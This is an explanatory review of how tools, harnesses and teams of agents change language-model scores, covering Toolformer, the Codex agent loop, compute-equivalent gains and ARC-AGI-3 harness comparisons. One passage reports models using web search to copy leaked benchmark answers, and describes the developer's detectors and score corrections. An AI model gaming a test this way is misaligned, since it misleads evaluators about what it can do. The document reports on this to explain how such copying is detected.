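# Tool use and multi-agent collaboration as drivers of AI task performance and capability growth

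## What agents, tools and teams of agents are, and how a gain is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes a text and continues it. By itself it can write a computer program but cannot run it, and it cannot look up today's weather. Developers work around such limits by connecting the model to other software, such as a search engine or a command line, and running it in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A language model run this way is called an agent. Developers also have several agents work on one task, and some experiments have used a hundred.

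An experiment can measure what changes when someone adds a tool or an agent and keeps everything else the same, but it can't divide the result into separate shares for the model, the tools and the other agents. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 long jobs with simulated robot arms, which the agents could see only through cameras. OpenAI's model gpt-6.1-sol completed 28 of them. Without its code tools, which it had used to measure positions in the camera images, it completed 13. A weaker model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, had all the tools and completed one. Taking away the tools therefore reduced the total by 15 jobs, and using the weaker model reduced it by 27. These differences can't be shares of the 28 completed jobs, because they add up to 42.

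### One agent and its tools

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the function's name and inputs, and other software executes it. Tools can bring in information (from a clock or a web search), change the world outside the model (by editing a file or sending an email) or compute (as a calculator does), and many do more than one of these.

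*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. At the start, the agent's history contains its standing instructions, a list of tools, the name of the working folder and the user's request. The model reads this history and calls a tool by writing a shell command that prints the README. The surrounding software runs the command, then adds the command (the action) and the printed file (the observation) to the history. The model reads the whole updated history and produces the next step. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. By then the agent has usually produced its main output, the edited file, and the message reports that it is done.

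Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in symbols. With $h_t$ for the history at step $t$,

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's choice of an action $\alpha_t$, $E$ is the environment that returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ means "append". In the README case, $h_0$ is the instructions and the request, $\alpha_0$ is the shell command, $o_0$ is the text of the file, and $h_1$ is all of these together. The model stays the same from step to step, and any information it has gathered about the task is in $h$.

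The agent therefore relies heavily on the history, but the context window limits how long the history can be. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Because the model rereads the history at each step, the total number of tokens it reads also grows much faster than the history. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the history after 100 steps is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about five million. Providers reduce the repeated work by storing the computation for the part of the text that has not changed. In the robot experiment, at least 90% of the tokens that the agents read were repeats of this kind. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

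An agent's harness, also called a *scaffold*, is all the software other than the model. It assembles the text, runs the commands, shortens the history and ends the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when its work is checked. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the definition as agent = model + harness, and credits a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026 with making it popular. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to company documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness more narrowly, as a system for context management meant to give the model everything useful for the next step and nothing misleading.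 That definition fits memory files and summaries well, but is a poorer fit for a sandbox with a disk limit. Under both definitions, a test score measures the model and harness together, and a change in the score can come from either.

### A second agent

Suppose the README's project has a client and a server, and two agents share the job. One reads the client's code and draws the diagram, and the other reads the server's code. Each runs its own loop with its own history, so neither history contains the whole project. The first agent's only information about the server comes from a message the second agent wrote.

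The division buys room, because two context windows hold more than one, and it costs detail. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the cost in terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message that an agent composes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more about the answer than the text it summarises, so a single agent that had read everything and made perfect use of it would do at least as well as one working from messages. The condition is a strong one. Models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive there. The inequality is also of little help when the material does not fit into one window in the first place.

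Two agents also produce two results, and something has to turn them into one. If the results are rival answers to the same problem, a verifier can choose between them by scoring each one, as a test suite does for a program or a proof checker does for a theorem. (A README diagram has no obvious verifier, so somebody would have to look at it.) If the results are parts of one product, each can pass its own check and the whole can still fail. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop's software that should apply a discount once but doesn't apply it at all. One agent fixes this in the pricing module, a second fixes it in the checkout module, and a third fixes an unrelated fault in the receipt. The paper's scoring formula, in which lower is better, starts at 3. Alone, the three edits lower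 the score by 2, 2 and 1. Together they lower it by only 1, because the customer now gets the discount twice. Dropping the checkout edit brings the score to 0. The separate checks alone don't reveal this, but a coordinator that combines them with the information that pricing and checkout affect the same part of the score can keep just one of those two edits, add the receipt edit and reach 0 without trying combinations.

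A team is a group of agents that exchange information while working on the same task. Teams differ mainly in which agents communicate with each other. In an orchestrator-worker team, one agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that works this way. A lead agent sends out helpers that search the web in parallel, each with its own context window, and report condensed findings. A flat team has no manager and no assigned roles. In the flat team that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, every agent has a private workspace and its own context, and all of them can read and post notes on a shared forum.

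In an independent group, by contrast, the members work on the same problem without communicating, and a vote, a verifier or a simple merging step produces the final answer from theirs. Researchers disagree on whether this is a multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues count it as one of four multi-agent designs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, classifies voting over separate samples as single-agent, because no call to the model receives another call's output. A claim that "multi-agent systems" beat single agents can therefore mean two things, depending on whether the author counts independent groups as multi-agent. A single-agent system is one loop with one history, even if it calls many tools or reviews its own draft.

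### Four kinds of gain

Adding an agent can improve a system's best result, how reliably it reaches a good one, the elapsed time, or the cost. Often some of these improve while others get worse. Fan and colleagues ran gpt-6.1-sol as a single agent controlling all the robot arms and as three kinds of team. The teams were faster but more expensive, and about equal to the single agent on the other two measures. All four set-ups completed between 27 and 29 of the 36 jobs, which is within the one or two jobs that a repeat run can differ by. The proportion of individual steps that went wrong at least once was also about the same. The teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast in the median job, and on the jobs with the most arms the median time was 5.5 hours for a controller with workers and 22 hours for the single agent. The single agent read the fewest tokens. Among the teams, the controller with workers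 read 1.9 times as many as the team that read the fewest.

That conclusion depends on allowing 24 hours per job. With a six-hour limit, the teams would have completed 22 or 23 jobs and the single agent 14. On a benchmark with a short deadline, the same gain in speed would look like a gain in ability, so the time limit is worth checking first in such a comparison.

The best result and reliability are also easy to confuse, since both come from running the same system several times. The usual measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first is $1-(1-p)^k$ and the second is $p^k$, so the gap between them widens as $k$ grows. Fan and colleagues ran one of their teams three times on the twelve hardest jobs. It completed 10, then 8, then 9, and no job failed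 all three times. The team therefore scores 100% if one success per job is enough, and 75% on average. If all three runs must succeed, it scores at most 58%, because the nine failures must have fallen on at least five different jobs.

The first figure suits someone who has a verifier and needs only one success, as with a proof. The last is closer to what matters in a factory, where a dropped part may break. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency over repeated runs as one dimension of reliability and warns that greater capability does not automatically make a system more reliable.

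### Percentages, points and equal budgets

The most quoted gains from teamwork are relative changes, which are close to useless without the starting score. In a test of financial analysis, part of a study of 260 configurations by Kim and colleagues, single agents scored 0.349 on average and teams with an orchestrator scored 0.631. The difference is 0.282, or 28 percentage points, which means the team solves about 28 more out of 100 such tasks. Dividing that difference by the starting score gives a relative improvement of 80.8%. In a planning test from the same study, the score fell by almost the same amount, from 0.568 to 0.282, but the relative change is only −50.3% because the starting score was higher. Anthropic reported that its research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, which could mean a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95.

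Neither way of writing the change shows what caused it. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds call the model ten times, where a single agent may call it once. Even without discussion, a model that answers a question five times and takes the majority answer is usually more accurate than one that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run scored 0.670 and a debate among five agents scored 0.715, an apparent gain of 0.045 for debate. A plain majority vote over five answers scored 0.747. Repeated answering therefore added about 0.076, and the debate scored 0.031 below the vote. The five votes were the debaters' own opening answers, so the group already had the better result before the discussion began.

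The vote also used far fewer tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers if each agent reads the other four agents' latest messages before the second round and an answer is about as long as the question. A compute-matched comparison gives the single agent, or the group that never communicates, the same allowance as the team. That allowance can be measured in reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, elapsed time, separate attempts, or calls to tools and verifiers, and no experiment can equalise all six at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to name the measures they match before they look at the results. Communication is then credited with a gain only if the team beats a non-communicating rival that used at least as much, while finding a rival that used no more and did as well is enough to deny the gain.

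A single agent does not always do better when budgets are matched. Wang and colleagues gave a small open model a machine-learning task, scored out of 100, and let it improve its solution for hours. One agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same budget as one agent working for twelve, but they finished in half the time and raised the average by 5.4 points. They also did better than agents that worked separately for six hours with the best result kept, a comparison that isolates the effect of sharing. These results come from one task and one model.

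## How tools raise what a model can do

When the same model answers the same questions with and without tools, the effect of the tools ranges from a very large gain to a loss. It depends mostly on what the model lacked without them, which may be the ability to do exact arithmetic, a piece of information, or any sign that its answer was wrong.

### Computation, information and feedback

*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) shows how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered a school word problem about a medical bill with and without a calculator. A cast costs $200, a doctor charges $300 an hour for a 30-minute visit, 30 painkillers cost $4 each, and parking costs $6 an hour for at least two hours. Without tools, the model wrote $200 + $45 + $120 + $12 = $477. The visit should have been $150, not $45, and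 the four numbers add up to $377, not $477. With a calculator available, the model wrote a tool call containing (30×300)/60 + 200 + (30×4) + (6×2). The calculator returned 482.0, the software added this to the model's history, and the model correctly gave it as the answer.

The calculator did the addition, but the $150 depended on the model's formula. The calculator would have added a $45 visit just as exactly. The model still had to turn the story into a formula, which it did correctly on the second run.

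A calendar tool gives a model the current date, which it can't work out through skill alone. Toolformer, a 2023 model that researchers at Meta trained to call five tools, learned from ordinary web text with tool calls inserted. In one example, a notice says that the "WL" will be open on Friday and then gives the date. A reader who has only reached "Friday" can't work out the date without knowing when the notice appeared. At that point the training text contains a call to the calendar, which returns "Today is Thursday, March 9, 2017", and the notice continues with March 10. Toolformer makes its own calls mid-sentence in the same way and uses the result to continue. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the model on questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. It answered 5.9% correctly with tool calls switched off and 27.3% with them on, although it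 used the calendar on only 54.8% of the questions.

Tools can also give a model feedback by returning evidence of a fault, though the model still has to find the cause. Suppose a coding agent is asked to write a function that returns the median, the middle value of a sorted list. Its first version sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. The agent tests the function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and sees that it returns 3 instead of 2.5. It then adds a line that averages the two middle values when the list has an even length, and the function passes the test. If every test list had contained an odd number of values, the first version would have passed and the tests would not have revealed the fault.

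Several agent designs from 2023 depend on this kind of correction. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes one called Reflexion, in which GPT-4 receives the outcome of a failed attempt, writes a note on what it could have done better, and gets that note in its prompt for the next attempt. Its scores rose in programming, reasoning and multi-step text tasks. An experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, also reviewed there, shows more clearly how much the checking itself helps. A small model trained on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles improved its score from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had verified them first. The feedback came from the same sort of tool, but reached the model through its training data.

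### From prompts to training

The simplest way to get a model to use a tool is to describe the tool in the prompt. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the prompt contains worked examples that alternate reasoning with an action and its result, and the model continues the pattern. Program-aided models, from Gao and colleagues, write a short program instead of doing a calculation themselves, and a Python interpreter runs it. Neither method changes the model. But Schick and colleagues point out that such prompts were tailored to tasks for which the researchers already knew the right tool.

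Toolformer was an attempt to have the model learn when to call a tool, without people labelling examples. The starting point was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and a handful of demonstrations for each tool. GPT-J proposed calls at many places in a large collection of web text, and software ran them. A filter then kept a call at position $i$ only if

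$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau.$$

Here $L_i^+$ is the model's loss on the words that follow when it has seen the call and its result. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual words, so lower is better. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The weights in the loss fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help the model predict the first few tokens that follow.

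The calendar call in the Friday notice scored 2.11. If the logarithms are natural, the call's result made the next few tokens about eight times as probable on average. A call that divided 85 by 23, in a sentence where 85 patients were 23% of a group, scored −0.02. Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J further on the text containing the surviving calls. The method uses text inefficiently, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also produced each call independently, so the training data had no examples of one tool's output going into another tool, and the model couldn't refine a search that returned the wrong page.

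Reinforcement learning can train a model on such sequences. The model attempts a whole task with its tools, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes the steps of highly rated attempts more likely. In 2021, before Toolformer, Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT by training GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser. They then used people's preferences between answers to train a scoring model for reinforcement learning. Later work based the reward on the tools' output. Luo and colleagues cite TRICE, a 2024 method that uses the results of running the tools to guide training and aims to reduce tool misuse.

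### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of 26 points in arithmetic and a rise of 19 points in factual recall are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score, then

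$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means the tool raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. A gain of 1 means the tool didn't raise the score.

Davidson and colleagues used published scores and ran no new experiments. For Toolformer, they used the results that Schick and colleagues reported, some of which are below, in percent. "Calls off" is the trained Toolformer model without access to its tools.

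| Test | Main tool | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | question answering | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | calculator | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Dateset (dates) | calendar | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| WebQS (general questions) | Wikipedia search | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| MLQA (questions in German) | translator | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

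Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use tools, scored 53.5 on T-REx, while GPT-3 scored 39.8. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, roughly 20 times GPT-J's $1.5 \times 10^{22}$. A model without tools would presumably need even more compute than GPT-3 to score 53.5, so the gain from tools is equivalent to multiplying GPT-J's training compute by more than 20. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure for arithmetic and dates. On general questions, Toolformer lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT, which was trained with about seven times GPT-J's compute, so the gain there is above 7. On multilingual questions, Toolformer did not consistently beat the original GPT-J, so the gain there is 1.

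Switching on translator calls raised the score in all six languages that Schick and colleagues tried, in German from 11.9 to 13.5. This recovered only part of what the German score had lost in the extra training, which had lowered it from 16.5 to 11.9, possibly because the new training text differed from what GPT-J had originally learned from.

Some of the figures above 20 are also due less to the tools than they appear to be. On the date questions, plain GPT-J scored 3.9 without a calendar and GPT-3 scored 0.8, so by the same comparison even an unmodified GPT-J would have a compute-equivalent gain above 20. On ASDiv, Toolformer with its tool calls turned off scored 14.8 and GPT-3 scored 14.0, so the extra training alone was enough to pass GPT-3. The calculator added another 25.6 points, which is strong evidence that it helped, but the lower bound of 20 doesn't depend on it. Davidson and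 colleagues warn more generally that where more training compute does little for a score, almost any improvement has a very large compute-equivalent gain. They also name Toolformer as one of two cases in which they had to compare models from different families, with different designs and training data.

The T-REx result is clearer evidence on this point, since GPT-3 beat Toolformer when Toolformer's calls were turned off. But Toolformer answered 98.1% of the factual questions by calling a tool that was itself a language model, which other researchers had trained to answer such questions. The estimate that the enhancement took about 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute covers only Toolformer's own extra training, not the training of the question-answering model. The estimate for running Toolformer also leaves out the compute used by calls to that model.

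The measure also leaves out human labour and the computation needed to run the model, which can be much larger than in Toolformer's case. An agent design called LATS, which tests its own code and searches through alternatives, let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming, a gain above 10, but used about 80 times the computation per answer. Nor does the measure show how broad an improvement is. A model with a calculator is not as good overall as one with 20 times the training. For tasks that a model can't do at all without tools, such as running a chemistry experiment, there is no $C'$, and Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead.

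Figures from 2023 can't be carried over to current models, because the gain depends on how good the model already is, and a better model may gain more or less. Schick and colleagues also trained four smaller models to use tools, and found that those below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing except from Wikipedia search. A model can also be good enough not to need the help. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, it came out smaller. They conclude that most of the enhancements they surveyed, including tools, are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, though they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates. A later section discusses what cheap improvements of this kind might mean for the speed of AI progress.

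### Scores with and without tools in 2026

For present models, the most direct evidence is a comparison of the same model's scores with and without tools. Developers publish such comparisons for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many fields. The answers are short and easy to check, but according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick internet search. Tools might therefore be expected to add little.

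Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a page of the same name about the evaluation. The 7.9-point gain is a net increase of about 198 correct answers, and the model may have missed some questions with tools that it had answered correctly without them. The tools let it search the web, open pages and run code. Its harness also shortened the history every 50,000 tokens and let the run continue up to three million tokens in total, so the gain may partly reflect a longer run.

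DeepSeek reported 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them for its DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. That 17.3-point gain is more than twice as large, but it doesn't show that this model uses tools better. DeepSeek didn't specify which tools it provided, and a model that starts with a lower score has more room to improve. Many published scores with tools have no matching score without them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2% with tools, which isn't enough to determine how much the tools added.

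A search engine can also raise a model's score by finding the exam's answers. For the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked known pages that discuss the questions, had another model read every transcript, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong. The number of cases seems small. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered the with-tools score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more (Anthropic, 2026). It made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and ran the problems again, and the model still solved five of them. The score for a multi-agent version fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections cover only the copying that the detectors catch.

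Tools can help much more on a task that depends on measurement. In the robot-arm experiment of Fan and colleagues, the model completed fewer than half as many jobs without its code tools. A model can often answer the exam questions from what it has learned, but it can't learn the position of an object on a table in advance, because the position is different every time.

### When tools make the answer worse

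A tool call can go wrong before the tool runs, as when GPT-J divided 85 by 23 because both numbers were in the sentence. The tool can also return something irrelevant. For a text with the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a 1971 rock single. The call still scored 0.92 on Toolformer's filter because the passage happened to make the next words easier to predict. Schick and colleagues think poor search results are one likely reason Toolformer did worse than GPT-3 on general questions.

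A model can still misuse a correct tool result. When Toolformer's calculator divides 400 by 1,400, it returns 0.29, which the model has to write as 29%. If the model copies 0.29 in front of the percent sign, the answer is 100 times too small. The calculator also rounds to two decimal places, so it returns zero for 1 divided by 300.

Unnecessary tool calls may be the more common problem. Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, and tested it on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and three sets of factual questions, including PopQA, which covers obscure subjects. They then had the model produce its own training data from TriviaQA and GSM8K questions. One version of the data contained only correct answers for which the model had used a tool, while a mixed version contained all correct answers, with or without tools. The percentages of correct answers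 were as follows.

| Questions | No tools | Tools offered | Trained on tool-use data | Trained on mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.9 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| GSM8K | 66.9 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| NQ-Open | 40.3 | 38.9 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| PopQA | 31.6 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 |

Just offering the tools lowered the score on three of the four sets. Training on tool-use data lowered it further, and in arithmetic the model ended up 18 points below its score without tools. It had learned to call tools on 75.2% of the arithmetic questions, up from 7.2%. The way the data was selected probably explains some of this, because a right answer that followed a tool call counted as a good example even if the model would have been right without the call. Toolformer's stricter filter required the call's result to improve the model's prediction.

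How much tools help also depends on how well the model does without them. On TriviaQA the model was right 77.9% of the time by itself, so tool calls could correct at most 22.1% of its answers and could spoil any of the rest. On PopQA it was wrong on more than two thirds of the questions, and there the tools helped. Toolformer also scored low on WebQS, answering fewer than one question in five correctly without tools. When Schick and colleagues changed a setting to make it call a tool on every question instead of on 8.5% of them, its score rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.

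When Luo and colleagues let the small Llama model use tools over several steps instead of one, its TriviaQA score fell from 75.8% to 54.8%. The larger 70-billion-parameter version did gain from tools in arithmetic. It scored 75.1% with tools and 45.8% without them under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format. With a plainer prompt and no tools it scored 66.0%, so about 20 of the 29 points came from the fixed-format prompt lowering the score without tools. On TriviaQA, the larger model's score fell from 88.8% to 77.7% when it had tools.

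Mixed training data did better because the model learned to use the tools less often. It called them on about 5% of the arithmetic questions and 35% of the PopQA questions. A stricter selection used only training questions that the model got right with tools and wrong without them. On a separate set of test questions, this selection did worse than the mixed data in all four subjects. The model trained on mixed data scored 35.3% on PopQA in that test, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools, but it was still about two points behind the original model in arithmetic.

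## How the software around a model changes its results

Two agents that run the same model can get very different scores if they use different harnesses (the software around the model). SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix reported faults in real software. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond the Model* (2026) that the best and worst harnesses for one model were 19.4 percentage points apart on the benchmark's public leaderboard. With one fixed harness, the gap between Claude models was 22.8 points.

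### What a harness decides

Before each call, the harness selects what the model will read. Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a harness whose parts they could switch on separately. If a command prints a long output, NanoHarness can save it to a file and show the model only the file's location and a short preview. When the history gets too long, it trims older material and leaves the latest 20 messages unchanged. If that isn't enough, it asks a model for a summary.

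Many models also write private reasoning to plan before they reply or call a tool. The harness can include this reasoning in the model's next input or drop it. If the harness drops it, the model can still see which actions it took, but not why.

A harness can also check the model's work and make it try again. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) had a small model simplify arithmetic expressions one step at a time. Their harness collected 16 suggestions for the next step, and a checker compared them with the correct one. The harness continued from a correct suggestion, or went back if all 16 were wrong. Most harnesses also limit how long an agent can run. Hu and colleagues stopped their agents after six hours or a fixed number of steps, whichever came first.

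In ProgramBench, an agent writes a complete program that should behave like an existing one, which the agent can run. With only a command line, the model Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88. Tested separately, dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files added 4.57 points, helper agents with jobs specific to this benchmark added 5.91, and shortening the history lowered the score by 4.86. With every part switched on, the score was 50.25, so the separate effects didn't add up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern.

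Shortening the history saved money because the model read 54% fewer tokens. But it may have been unnecessary, since much of what the harness removed would probably have fitted within the 350,000-token limit. Without shortening, the history averaged about 38,000 tokens, calculated by dividing the tokens read by the number of steps.

The full harness also changed how long agents explored before they started writing. In one case that Hu and colleagues selected, the agent with only a command line ran the existing program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 43 trial runs and passed 68%. In another case, the agent with only a command line started writing too soon, after 3 trial runs, and passed 62% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 45 trial runs and passed 75%.

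### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The model receives each frame as text and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the model's number of actions on each level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. Up to a cap, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

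so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more. Forgetting is therefore expensive, because a model that has to rediscover a rule uses up actions.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on 55 unpublished games. The Standard harness carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and shortens long histories with the same compaction that Codex uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort.

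| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best, and they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the adapter added 35.9 points and, unusually for such an improvement, cut the cost by about a third. It was also about 3.7 times as fast on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level.

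TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If that setting turns private reasoning off, preserving private reasoning can't explain the 61.5-point difference in the last row. The handling of the conversation history would be the more likely cause. Small differences within the table mean little, because ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages.

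OpenAI had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

One setting preserved Sol's private reasoning. The official harness discarded it after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. With its earlier reasoning available, Sol spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies. The other setting, compaction, kept a shortened record of earlier messages, whereas the official harness dropped the oldest ones once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The dropped messages could include the moves that first revealed a rule. Sol produced about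 a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports the gain only for both settings together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

ARC Prize kept its harness minimal because a harness built around particular games contains a person's solution to that kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a score achieved with such a harness is a poor measure of general intelligence. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on all 25, including those the researchers had not been able to see. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with and without the harness.

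This objection is weaker against OpenAI's two settings, because OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex and didn't write them for these games, and because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same interface. ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels.

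Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW notes that Sol's came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Harnesses that strong models build for weaker ones

A strong model can also write the harness for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,900 questions about what characters in short stories believe and want. A stronger "builder" model received the task's rules, 195 questions with answers, and a demonstration of how to call the weaker model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The builder could write any program around the weaker model, test it on those questions and revise it. A person then ran the finished harness on the full test. Neither model received any further training.

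GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% by itself and averaged 76.3% over 57 runs with harnesses. Every run beat the original score. The model reached 91.2% with the best harness, which GPT-5.5 wrote, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a harness. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own harness, which means that much of the benefit didn't require a stronger model to write it.

UserHarness, which people had designed for such questions, reached 93.9% with GPT-5.4-mini. It stayed ahead on three of the four sets of questions:

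| Questions about | No harness | Best model-built harness | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a character noticed a change (BigToM) | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Beliefs about other people's beliefs (Hi-ToM) | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Goals and beliefs behind household actions (MMToM-QA) | 41% | 84% | 98% |
| Several people's goals and beliefs (MuMA-ToM) | 47% | 88% | 96% |

The pattern fits how the harnesses worked. Suppose someone swaps the milk in a jug for water while Anna is out, and the question is what Anna thinks the jug contains. If stories like this always state whether the character saw the swap, a short program can find that statement and choose the answer. BigToM's questions are regular enough for this. Working out a goal from a series of ambiguous actions is much harder to reduce to rules.

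In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without GPT-5.4-mini. In another run, which scored 87.9%, they answered practically all of them. Qian and colleagues describe the method as a transfer of capability from a strong model to a weak one, but in that run the weak model did almost nothing. The result is useful to someone who needs those questions answered cheaply, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5.4-mini has become better at understanding people.

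Harnesses can also lower the score of a model that is already good at a task. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 76.1% and gained 11 points on average, mostly from BigToM, but its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set.

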